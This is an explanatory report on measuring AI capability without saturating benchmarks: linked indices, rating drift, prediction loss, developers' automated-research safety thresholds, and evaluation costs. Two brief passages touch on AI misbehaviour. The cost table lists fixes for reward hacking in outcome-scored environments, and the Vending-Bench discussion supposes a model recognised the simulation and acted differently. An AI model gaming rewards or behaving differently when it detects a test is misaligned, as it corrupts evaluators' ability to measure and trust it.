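There is some reason to treat equal steps on the ECI as equal gains, because on any one benchmark the formula assumes that each additional point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. But hardly any benchmark is informative about both 2024 and 2026 models, so the relative size of steps at the two ends of the scale depends on the assumed curve and on the models in between. Ho and colleagues think the difficulty of the newest benchmarks is probably somewhat overestimated because few models do well on them yet. Such an error could stretch the top of the scale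 and make steady progress look like acceleration.

A test for acceleration can also give false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran theirs on simulated data with steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. In the real data, they found that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

Other measures partly support that earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found a change of pace in the ECI and some other measures when reasoning models appeared, but none in an index built from WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no external tools. Developers may have trained their models less for such conditions. If so, the acceleration was real but limited to the kinds of work developers had concentrated on.

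Outsiders can't settle the question in Anthropic's case. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few results connect it to the public index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

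### Models that nobody can run again

To link two tests through shared models, evaluators have to run old models on new tests. They can't do that once a developer withdraws a model from service. If nobody saved the model's answers to individual items, evaluators may have only its old percentage score.

When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, so a chart of all 33 combines results from two suites. Those 14 models link the suites, because any change in their horizons must come from the tasks or the testing method, not the models.

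Models with downloadable weights are safer reference points because anyone who keeps a copy can run them years later. But they tend to be weaker than the best closed models, and a model that fails nearly every item on a new test is useless for linking that test's scores to earlier ones. Evaluators therefore need to add stronger reference models as the test gets harder.

Even when evaluators can still run a model, a better scaffold or a larger token budget can raise its score, and evaluators who ignore the change when fitting scores will attribute the gain to the model. Many of the results in the ECI came from outside Epoch AI and used different scaffolds for different models. Evaluators can measure the effect by running a few models under both the old and the new conditions, but it may differ between models. An old model with a short context window, for example, can't use a budget of millions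 of tokens.

Human baselines also become outdated. ForecastBench, for example, still uses human forecasts from 2024 for comparison. Comparing results by percentile, as MathArena does, assumes that each year's contestants are equally good. If contestants improve, or if stronger students stop entering, the same percentile represents a different level of ability.

### How ratings drift

Ratings already link models from different years, because a chain of shared opponents connects every model to every other. But the votes in that chain were cast in different years, by different people asking different questions. The Bradley–Terry model gives each AI model one fixed strength, so it cannot represent a change in what voters want.

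Suppose a rating site fixes one old model at 1,000 points, and a newer model beats it in 64% of contests, which gives the newer model a rating of 1,100. A year later, visitors ask harder questions that reveal more of the difference between the two, and the newer model wins 76% of the time. Based on the new votes alone, its rating would be 1,200, although neither model has changed. A rating fitted to all the votes would fall between 1,100 and 1,200, depending on how many votes came from each year.

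A small rise in the top rating from one year to the next may mean that progress has slowed or that the requests have become too easy to separate strong models.

A site could detect much of this drift by permanently keeping a few unchanged models in its contests and checking whether their results against one another stay the same. Some votes would then go to models that visitors no longer want to use. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found steady results for unchanged pairs in 2024, which is reassuring for that year, but those results don't cover the longer requests that Arena began to include in 2026.

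### A yardstick that stays the same

Another approach is to keep the test fixed and use a score that doesn't saturate as quickly as a percentage. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes *prediction loss* for this purpose. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Language models begin their training by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Their loss on a new text measures how well they predict it:

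$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 50% every time has a loss of 0.69. Its *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, is 2, which is equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens.

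OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The recent model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

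If every model predicts the same text and a formula scores the predictions without a judge, scores from different years can be compared directly, with no adjustment to put them on a common scale. However, outsiders can't check the results, because the text has to stay private to prevent contamination.

The loss can't fall to zero, because some of any text is unpredictable. A programmer might name a variable "count" or "total", and the earlier code may not show which. As with the Brier score, the expected loss is the sum of the model's avoidable error and an unavoidable part that depends only on the text. Nobody knows how large the unavoidable part is. If it were 0.6, the improvement from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed about half of GPT-4's avoidable error, compared with about a quarter if it were 0.3. The test could therefore be much closer to saturation than it looks from the loss figures.

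Equal reductions in loss don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. The sevenfold acceleration for OpenAI and the 1.9-fold acceleration for Anthropic don't conflict, because the figures measure different things on different scales.

Different companies' results are comparable only if they use the same text and account for how each model divides it into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, so their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring loss per character would remove the difference. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer and OpenAI made no correction, the slow progress before 2026 was somewhat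 faster than the figures show, and the acceleration is smaller than sevenfold.

Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. One possible reason is that OpenAI used code, which newer models see more of in training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), found that models' losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated. This weakens that objection, though he tested open models rather than OpenAI's.

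A more serious limitation is that loss covers only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool, but points out that it excludes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write programs. In OpenAI's data, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and scores 27 points higher on the ECI.

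Ivanov used 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to predict a model's ECI score from its loss after pretraining and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a chart of loss misses about half of the progress measured by ECI.

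## What does a score without a maximum tell its reader?

Linking can put scores from 2024 and 2026 on one scale, but a reader still has to work out what a number on that scale means. A *ranking score* shows how a model compares with other models, while an *ability score* shows what the model can do. Schools use both kinds. For example, a pupil may come third in the class or pass a test on the twelve times table.

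Arena's ratings are ranking scores, so a reader who sees a rise from 1,500 to 1,600 can't tell whether the new model's reports are any good. If judges prefer the new model's report to the old model's 64% of the time, the new model is rated 100 points higher. With that same preference rate, the gap would be 100 points whether the share of reports a client could use rose from 5% to 10% or from 90% to 95%.

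At the other extreme, a solved problem stays solved whatever other models do. GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture, but that proof doesn't give a success rate. Astra failed on most of the other problems in the same set, so the proof alone is a poor guide to how it will do on the next problem.

Most evaluations fall somewhere in between. Games and duels are close to Arena's ratings because the result depends on who else takes part. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is also close to them because its scores depend on the models and benchmarks in the fit. A raw Brier score measures accuracy on one set of questions, but ForecastBench's adjustment turns it into a comparison with the market or with other forecasters. A refreshed test gives an ability score for one batch of questions, although only the ranking can safely be applied to the next batch. Bank balances and speedups record what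 a model achieved under set conditions. A time horizon is a broader claim about ability because it predicts success on tasks the model has never tried.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) objects to scales derived from a population of models, because that population changes quickly. It proposes rating the level of each demand an item makes, such as attention or quantitative reasoning, and then relating those levels to human performance. Human abilities change far more slowly than those of AI models, so the reference point would last longer.

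The same answers can be ranked against each other or scored on a fixed scale. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses AI judges to look for differences between models in answers that are already correct. A judge can pick the better of two answers, which produces a ranking, or score one answer from 1 to 10, where 3 stands for the average person and 6 for the top 1% of people. But the scoring judge is given only the question and the answer, so a 3 depends on the judge's own estimate of the average person.

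### What one more unit means

| Unit | One more unit | Zero | Human reference | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | One more item in a hundred correct | Nothing correct (guessing alone gives 25% on four-option questions) | Sometimes, as with school contests | 60% on two tests means equal ability |
| Rating points | Odds of beating any given opponent rise by 0.6% | Nothing, since someone sets it by hand | Rarely | A higher rating means the work is good enough to use |
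| Dollars | One more dollar under the test's rules | No money left, which is a loss if the model started with $500 | For Vending-Bench 2, only an estimate of what a strong strategy could earn | The model would earn as much in a real business |
| Hours of human work | A large gain at one hour, and a negligible one at 40 | No model reaches it, because the fitted curve never gives exactly zero | Built in, though many long tasks have only estimated times | The model can do any job of that length |
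| Brier score | 0.01 more is the cost of always saying 60% when the true probability is 70% | Certain and right every time | Yes, but ForecastBench's dates from 2024 | Scores on different questions are comparable |
| Problems solved | One more particular problem has an answer | No successes, whether the model came close or not | People had failed to solve it, though perhaps few had tried | The count is a success rate |

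For time horizons, doublings make a better unit than hours, although researchers dispute whether each doubling takes the same gain in ability.

### Does the number measure the ability it names?

A reader who understands a score's unit may still misjudge the model, because the test may measure something other than the ability it is named for. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and offers a checklist for designing new ones. It warns that weak links between tasks and abilities can lead to unsupported scientific claims and misguided policy.

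Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score is always an inference. Anyone who treats it as evidence of ability, they say, already has a theory of ability, usually without stating it. They showed by experiment that a model's reported performance can depend strongly on the evaluator's assumptions.

Claude Fable 5.2 earned less on Vending-Bench 2 than the older Claude Opus 4.7. Fable may be worse at running a business, or it may have recognised the simulation and become too suspicious of suppliers and customers. The first explanation predicts a poor result in a real shop and the second predicts a better one, but the balance doesn't show which is right.

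*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that evaluators may also confuse what they want to measure with the number they use to measure it. This mistake is easy to make on a scale with no maximum, because the number can keep rising after it stops measuring the intended ability, as when voters reward an answer's layout instead of its accuracy.

### Cut-offs in safety frameworks

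Several AI developers have written frameworks that call for stronger precautions once their models reach a certain level of ability. Such a threshold has to mean the same thing next year, and it needs a test that still works at that level. Rating points would be a poor choice for setting the threshold, since a model's rating can change when new rivals or voters arrive.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated AI research that the company's models can reach in two ways. The models could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress could become twice as fast, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Twice as fast means two years' normal progress in one year, so if computing power and algorithms together normally bring a ninefold gain each year, the doubled rate would bring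 an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic has a fixed test set called CoBench. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it consists of problems that Anthropic has already solved, and a model has to find the cause of each one. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model known as Model 2 scored 62.8%.

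These percentages understate how many such problems the models can solve, because Anthropic left out those that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved reliably. If those made up half of the original pool and Model 2 could solve them all, it would score about 81% on the whole pool. CoBench is also better at showing that a model can't replace the staff than at showing that it can. To replace them, a model must be able to diagnose problems they have already solved, but it could do that and still be bad at choosing what to work on.

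Anthropic measures the rate with AECI, its own version of the ECI. Model 2 gained 12.5 points on CoBench but only 1.5 on AECI, or about a month's progress. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built the model for internal research and didn't give it the usual range of general skills. If so, a general index could miss the kind of progress this threshold concerns.

The cut-off is also too precise for the measurement. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a third-party digest, reports that by the time of Mythos Preview, AECI was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on the calculation. Anthropic attributed this to human research, so it judged that the threshold didn't apply. An index measures how fast models improve, not who improved them, so it can't test that explanation.

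In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". No available measure is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, and METR's estimate for AECI since October 2025 had an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

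### What developers do when a measure runs out

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the research threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says the company's risk report for that month relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers of the report can't check this evidence.

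By August, saturation had made the judgement even harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a change to the threshold. A threshold defined by what matters, instead of by a test score, can therefore also change.

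In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that internal measures showed no sustained doubling caused by AI. On 10 November, according to Zinner, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. One good reason to allow this is that a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic admitted that it had once recognized an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts.

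Another response is to extrapolate. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported that the model completed two of three research tasks that would take a person more than 40 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted the model's gain on the capability index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that gives 12 × 2<sup>2.86</sup>, or about 87 hours. This figure is an extrapolation, not a measurement, because METR's suite at the time had no task longer than 30 hours.

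OpenAI's highest threshold for self-improvement is also a rate, a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines the "generational improvement" whose speed it would measure. The post proposes stopping when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body making the decision. That threshold is far easier to understand, but two working months are about 340 hours, and METR would need many tasks of that length with reliable human completion times. If the horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach 340 hours in about eleven months. If METR overestimated the length of its longest tasks by a factor of two, developers would stop 3.6 months too early.

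A model either reaches or does not reach each of Google's thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research. FutureSearch reports that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached.

### A limit that keeps its number but not its meaning

Prediction loss on a fixed text avoids the problem of range for now. OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed using it to set shared limits. As Kaplan describes the idea, developers would agree not to go below a given loss until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

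Loss would stay comparable from year to year, but models with the same loss would become more capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimated that open models gained 6.9 points a year at constant loss. If closed models improve at that rate, a loss limit set today would allow models about 14 points stronger in two years. The limit would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

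Larsen, Lifland and Westover add in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that developers could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter "Z" could be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to be within the limit. They still think a limit on loss would be better than nothing, but they prefer other ways to slow development.

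### The case for a known set of questions

Fixed test sets have the advantage that anyone with access can read the items, run them again and see what a model got wrong. If the conditions stay the same and the items don't leak, 85% on CoBench will also mean the same thing next year.

A perfect score can also answer a practical question. Suppose an insurer draws 200 claim forms at random from its files and a model processes all of them correctly. If the model's true failure rate were *q*, the chance of a perfect run would be (1 − *q*)<sup>200</sup>, which falls below 5% once *q* exceeds 1.5%. The insurer can therefore be fairly confident that the model fails on no more than about three forms in 200, even if three other models also got everything right. A rating would have separated the four models, but the insurer couldn't have learned from it whether any of them was reliable enough.

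A full score is weak evidence of how a model would do on harder work. This matters most for safety thresholds, where the concern is what the model can do beyond the test. The 1.5% limit, for example, applies only to forms like those in the sample. If next year's claims are more complicated, the insurer has to draw a new sample.

A developer can use a fixed test to show that a model is still below a dangerous level, provided the items resemble the dangerous work and the evaluators got the model's best performance. Once the model passes, the test can no longer show this, and the developer needs harder items or another kind of evidence. An open-ended scale would still produce a score, but unless that score is based on tasks near the model's limit, it is no better evidence of safety than a perfect score on the fixed test.

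## What do these evaluations cost compared with a fixed test set?

Tasks near a strong model's limit are usually the most expensive to test. A fixed test set needs most of its human work at the start, while evaluations designed never to saturate often need less work at the start and more later. For some of these, evaluators also have to wait for results.

### An ordinary agent test can already cost thousands of dollars

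The best public accounts of running costs come from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents on fixed sets of tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Before the team wrote shared software to run the benchmarks, setting up a single one could take someone a week. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) gives the cost of testing one agent on each of seven of these benchmarks. The median ranged from $22 to $276 depending on the benchmark, and the most expensive test cost $2,829.

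The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of test. *EarthVerse* (2026), a test of scientific agents, cost $43 to run with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and $3,272 with Claude Fable 5.

The table compares fixed test sets with the seven other kinds of evaluation. A dash means there is no figure.

| Kind of evaluation | Building | Running | Grading | Waiting | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
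| Fixed test set | Some weeks of a mathematician's time per problem (FrontierMath Tier 4) | Medians of $22 to $276 per agent (seven agent benchmarks) | Usually a program | Hours, if tasks run in parallel | 19 of 50 problems corrected or deleted (Tier 4) |
| Refreshed question pool | Mostly automatic (SWE-rebench) | — | Usually a program | — | About 200 new questions a month, with up to 50 models rerun (LiveBench) |
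| Ratings | No questions or answers to write | — | 27,193 votes for one model (Arena) | Until enough votes arrive | Corrections for new biases |
| Games and duels | Models write the puzzles (The Token Games) | About $2,350 for 18 models (The Token Games) | A program | — | Rule changes when one strategy dominates (Werewolf) |
| Environments scored by outcome | — | $104 to $810 per run, with several runs per model (Vending-Bench 2) | A program | — | Fixes for reward hacking |
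| Time horizons | About four expert attempts per task (METR) | About 1,000 runs per model | A program, plus people who review suspicious runs | At least one to two weeks | Longer tasks as models improve |
| Forecasts | Mostly automatic (ForecastBench) | — | The events themselves | 50 days to join the leaderboard, ten years for some answers | 500 questions every two weeks |
| Unsolved problems | 18 new Lean statements to write and review (FrontierMath Erdős) | Roughly $20,000 for one model (FrontierMath Erdős) | Lean, or 30 referees for 39 solutions (First Proof) | Up to 72 hours of working time per problem | Removing or filtering out solved problems |

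The running costs of these evaluations and fixed test sets overlap considerably. Five runs of Vending-Bench 2 cost about $4,000 for GPT-6 Astra, not much more than the most expensive run on a fixed agent benchmark. Long tasks use many tokens whether or not the score has a maximum.

### Failed attempts cost more than successful ones

A model can stop once it has solved a task, but a model that is failing often continues until its budget runs out. *AutoformBench* (2026), a fixed set of 341 tasks in Lean, reports a total cost of $125,606 for nine models to attempt every task. A failed run cost $57 on average and a successful one $28. Tasks that no model solved accounted for 24% of the total, although they couldn't be used to rank the models.

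FrontierMath Erdős consists almost entirely of such tasks. The official run of GPT-6 Astra probably cost about $37,000. Epoch AI puts it at roughly $20,000, nearly all of it for failures, but that figure assumes the intended limit of $300 per problem. The software used the wrong prices, so each attempt that hit the limit actually cost $545 to $572.

Adamczewski and Bloom calculate an expected cost of about $10,000 per solved problem, based on the $300 limit and two successes. All of Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 and solved five problems, or at least $44,000 per problem, so solving more of the set was much more expensive than solving the first two. But unlike correct answers on a fixed test, which the examiner already knows, the solutions were new mathematics.

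For tests with many earlier results, Ndzomga suggests running new agents only on tasks that earlier agents solved 30% to 70% of the time, since these are the most informative. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and mostly preserved the agents' rankings, though it predicted their full scores less reliably.

Savings on question-and-answer tests can be far larger. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that researchers cut MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Nobody can shorten a test of unsolved problems this way, because there are too few successes to identify the informative problems.

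### When people cost more than computing

METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, an advertisement for people to attempt its tasks, offers $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. At those rates, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $16,000 to $40,000. Timing 50 such tasks, at four attempts each, would cost $800,000 to $2 million, even if every attempt succeeded. This is probably why METR relies mostly on estimates for its longest tasks.

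Evaluating a model also takes staff time, and METR doesn't have the capacity to measure every release. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon.

First Proof is the clearest case of grading costing more than running the systems. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the second round cost $117 to run for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and $1,014 to $4,799 for each of the three university systems, or about $9,100 in total. Thirty referees then graded the 39 solutions, mainly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. If all of them attended both days, grading took 60 working days, or about a day and a half per solution. The third round again needed thirty experts, for five systems, according to *From Solvers to Research*.

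Lean makes grading almost free, but the model has to write a formal proof, so some of the money saved on referees is spent on tokens instead. Fixed tests can also be expensive to grade. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Hugging Face puts the cost of running OpenAI's o1 on it at about $8,000. Grading costs another $1,320 with a small AI judge, or about $16,600 with o1.

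Forecasts need no graders and little computing. If a model uses 20,000 tokens on each of ForecastBench's 500 questions, at $10 per million tokens, the whole set costs $100, though a system that combines several models would cost more. Delay is a bigger drawback. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so a 50-day wait for results can take up most of the time that a model is its developer's best.

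### Cost per month of useful life

A test that costs a lot to build can still be good value if it lasts. Its monthly cost is

$$\frac{B}{L} + U + R$$

where *B* is the cost of building it, *L* is its useful life in months, *U* is the monthly upkeep and *R* is the monthly cost of running models on it.

Suppose a fixed set costs $420,000 to write and lasts 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did. Evaluators test five new models a month on it, at $200 each. A refreshed test costs $70,000 to build, but new questions and checks cost another $15,000 every month. Evaluators also have to run each new batch on 30 models, old and new, at $100 each, so that the models' scores are comparable.

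| | Building, per month | Upkeep | Running | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, lasting 14 months | $30,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $31,000 |
| Refreshed test, over 14 months | $5,000 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $23,000 |
| Fixed set, lasting 28 months | $15,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| Refreshed test, over 28 months | $2,500 | $15,000 | $3,000 | $20,500 |

With these invented prices, the fixed set is cheaper if it lasts more than about 21 months, but nobody knows a test's lifetime when paying for it. Assuming no upkeep is also optimistic. If correcting faulty problems cost another $70,000, the 14-month set would cost $36,000 a month.

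The refreshed test may become more expensive too, because its questions have to get harder as models improve. If that raised its upkeep to $25,000 a month, its total cost would average $33,000 a month over 14 months, more than the fixed set without corrections. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that this will generally happen, since few people can write questions that separate the best models and training more of them takes years. Its claim that replacement costs will accelerate depends on an assumption about how the cost of a question grows with model ability, but the shortage of experts is a problem even if that assumption is wrong.

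### A bigger budget can look like a better model

Cutting the token budget for each task saves money but changes the score. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed models 10 to 1,000 times as many tokens as usual. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of command-line work, and newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets. The rules for submitting answers also affected scores. In one version, models could submit up to 999 answers and learned each time whether they were right, an advantage few people have when working on a real problem.

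The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the budget on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14. At AISI's earlier estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time, that gain is equivalent to about 13 months of progress. The larger budget also made the recent trend about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

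A fixed budget limits long tasks most because they need the most tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. At an average price of $1 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $1,000. Running each of 50 week-long tasks six times would then cost at least $300,000 per model. An evaluator who can't afford that may underestimate the model's time horizon.

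More computing doesn't help on every evaluation. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

Ratings also depend on budgets. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), every agent system's rating rose as its budget grew from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, partly because a larger budget allows more attempts. If one contestant makes ten independent attempts and an equally able rival makes one, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to come from the first contestant. If that contestant can tell which of its attempts is best, those ten-to-one odds correspond to a 400-point Elo lead.

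Evaluators can limit dollars or tokens, and either choice can skew comparisons between models. If OpenAI halved Astra's price, a $300 limit would buy twice as many tokens. Astra's $405 disproof of Erdős problem 1 would then cost about $203 and count towards its official score, although the model hadn't changed. A token limit avoids this, but it allows the same number of tokens to models whose prices in EarthVerse ranged from $0.28 to $50 per million tokens.

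McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of score against budget instead of a single number. The curve is the most informative option but also the most expensive. METR (2026) mentions a reason to keep the budget low even when money is available. Without a low limit, AISI's success rates on some tasks were too high to calculate a time horizon. A tight budget can thus keep a test from saturating, but the score then measures efficiency as well as ability.

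### Who can afford to repeat a result, and who pays?

Agents' results vary from run to run, so a single run is weak evidence. Hugging Face estimates that repeating the Princeton evaluations eight times would raise their cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that such costs shut out many academic groups and have helped private firms such as Artificial Analysis take over the work. Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* has stopped adding new models for now because, according to Hugging Face, its team is concentrating on reliability.

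Small tests are still affordable. *CFAgentBench* (2026) has 40 construction-finance tasks, and running all of them five times would cost about $35 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or $57 with Claude Opus 4.8. For larger tests, published logs let outsiders check the grading without paying for new runs. First Proof publishes its systems' logs along with the solutions and referee reports.

The companies with the most money for evaluation also make the models. First Proof asked for donations from companies whose systems it was considering testing, and received unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helps pay for the problems and the grading, including modest research funding for referees, but none of it goes to the editors or directors. The referees graded blind, and the people who contributed problems agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. These are good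 protections against biased grading, though First Proof could still struggle if it lost a donor.

Epoch AI says its main cost for FrontierMath: Open Problems is paying mathematicians, because the problems and verifiers take a lot of work. It sells access to the verifiers to help fund the benchmark's expansion. Any party may buy access, but so far only OpenAI has. OpenAI also funded the original FrontierMath, but Epoch developed Open Problems independently, with support from Schmidt Sciences, and is its sole owner.

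A verifier contains no solution that could leak, so selling one is safer than selling an answer key. But a company that buys a verifier can test thousands of attempts in private, use the results to train a model and announce only the successes. Epoch also stopped displaying failed AI attempts on its site in June 2026.
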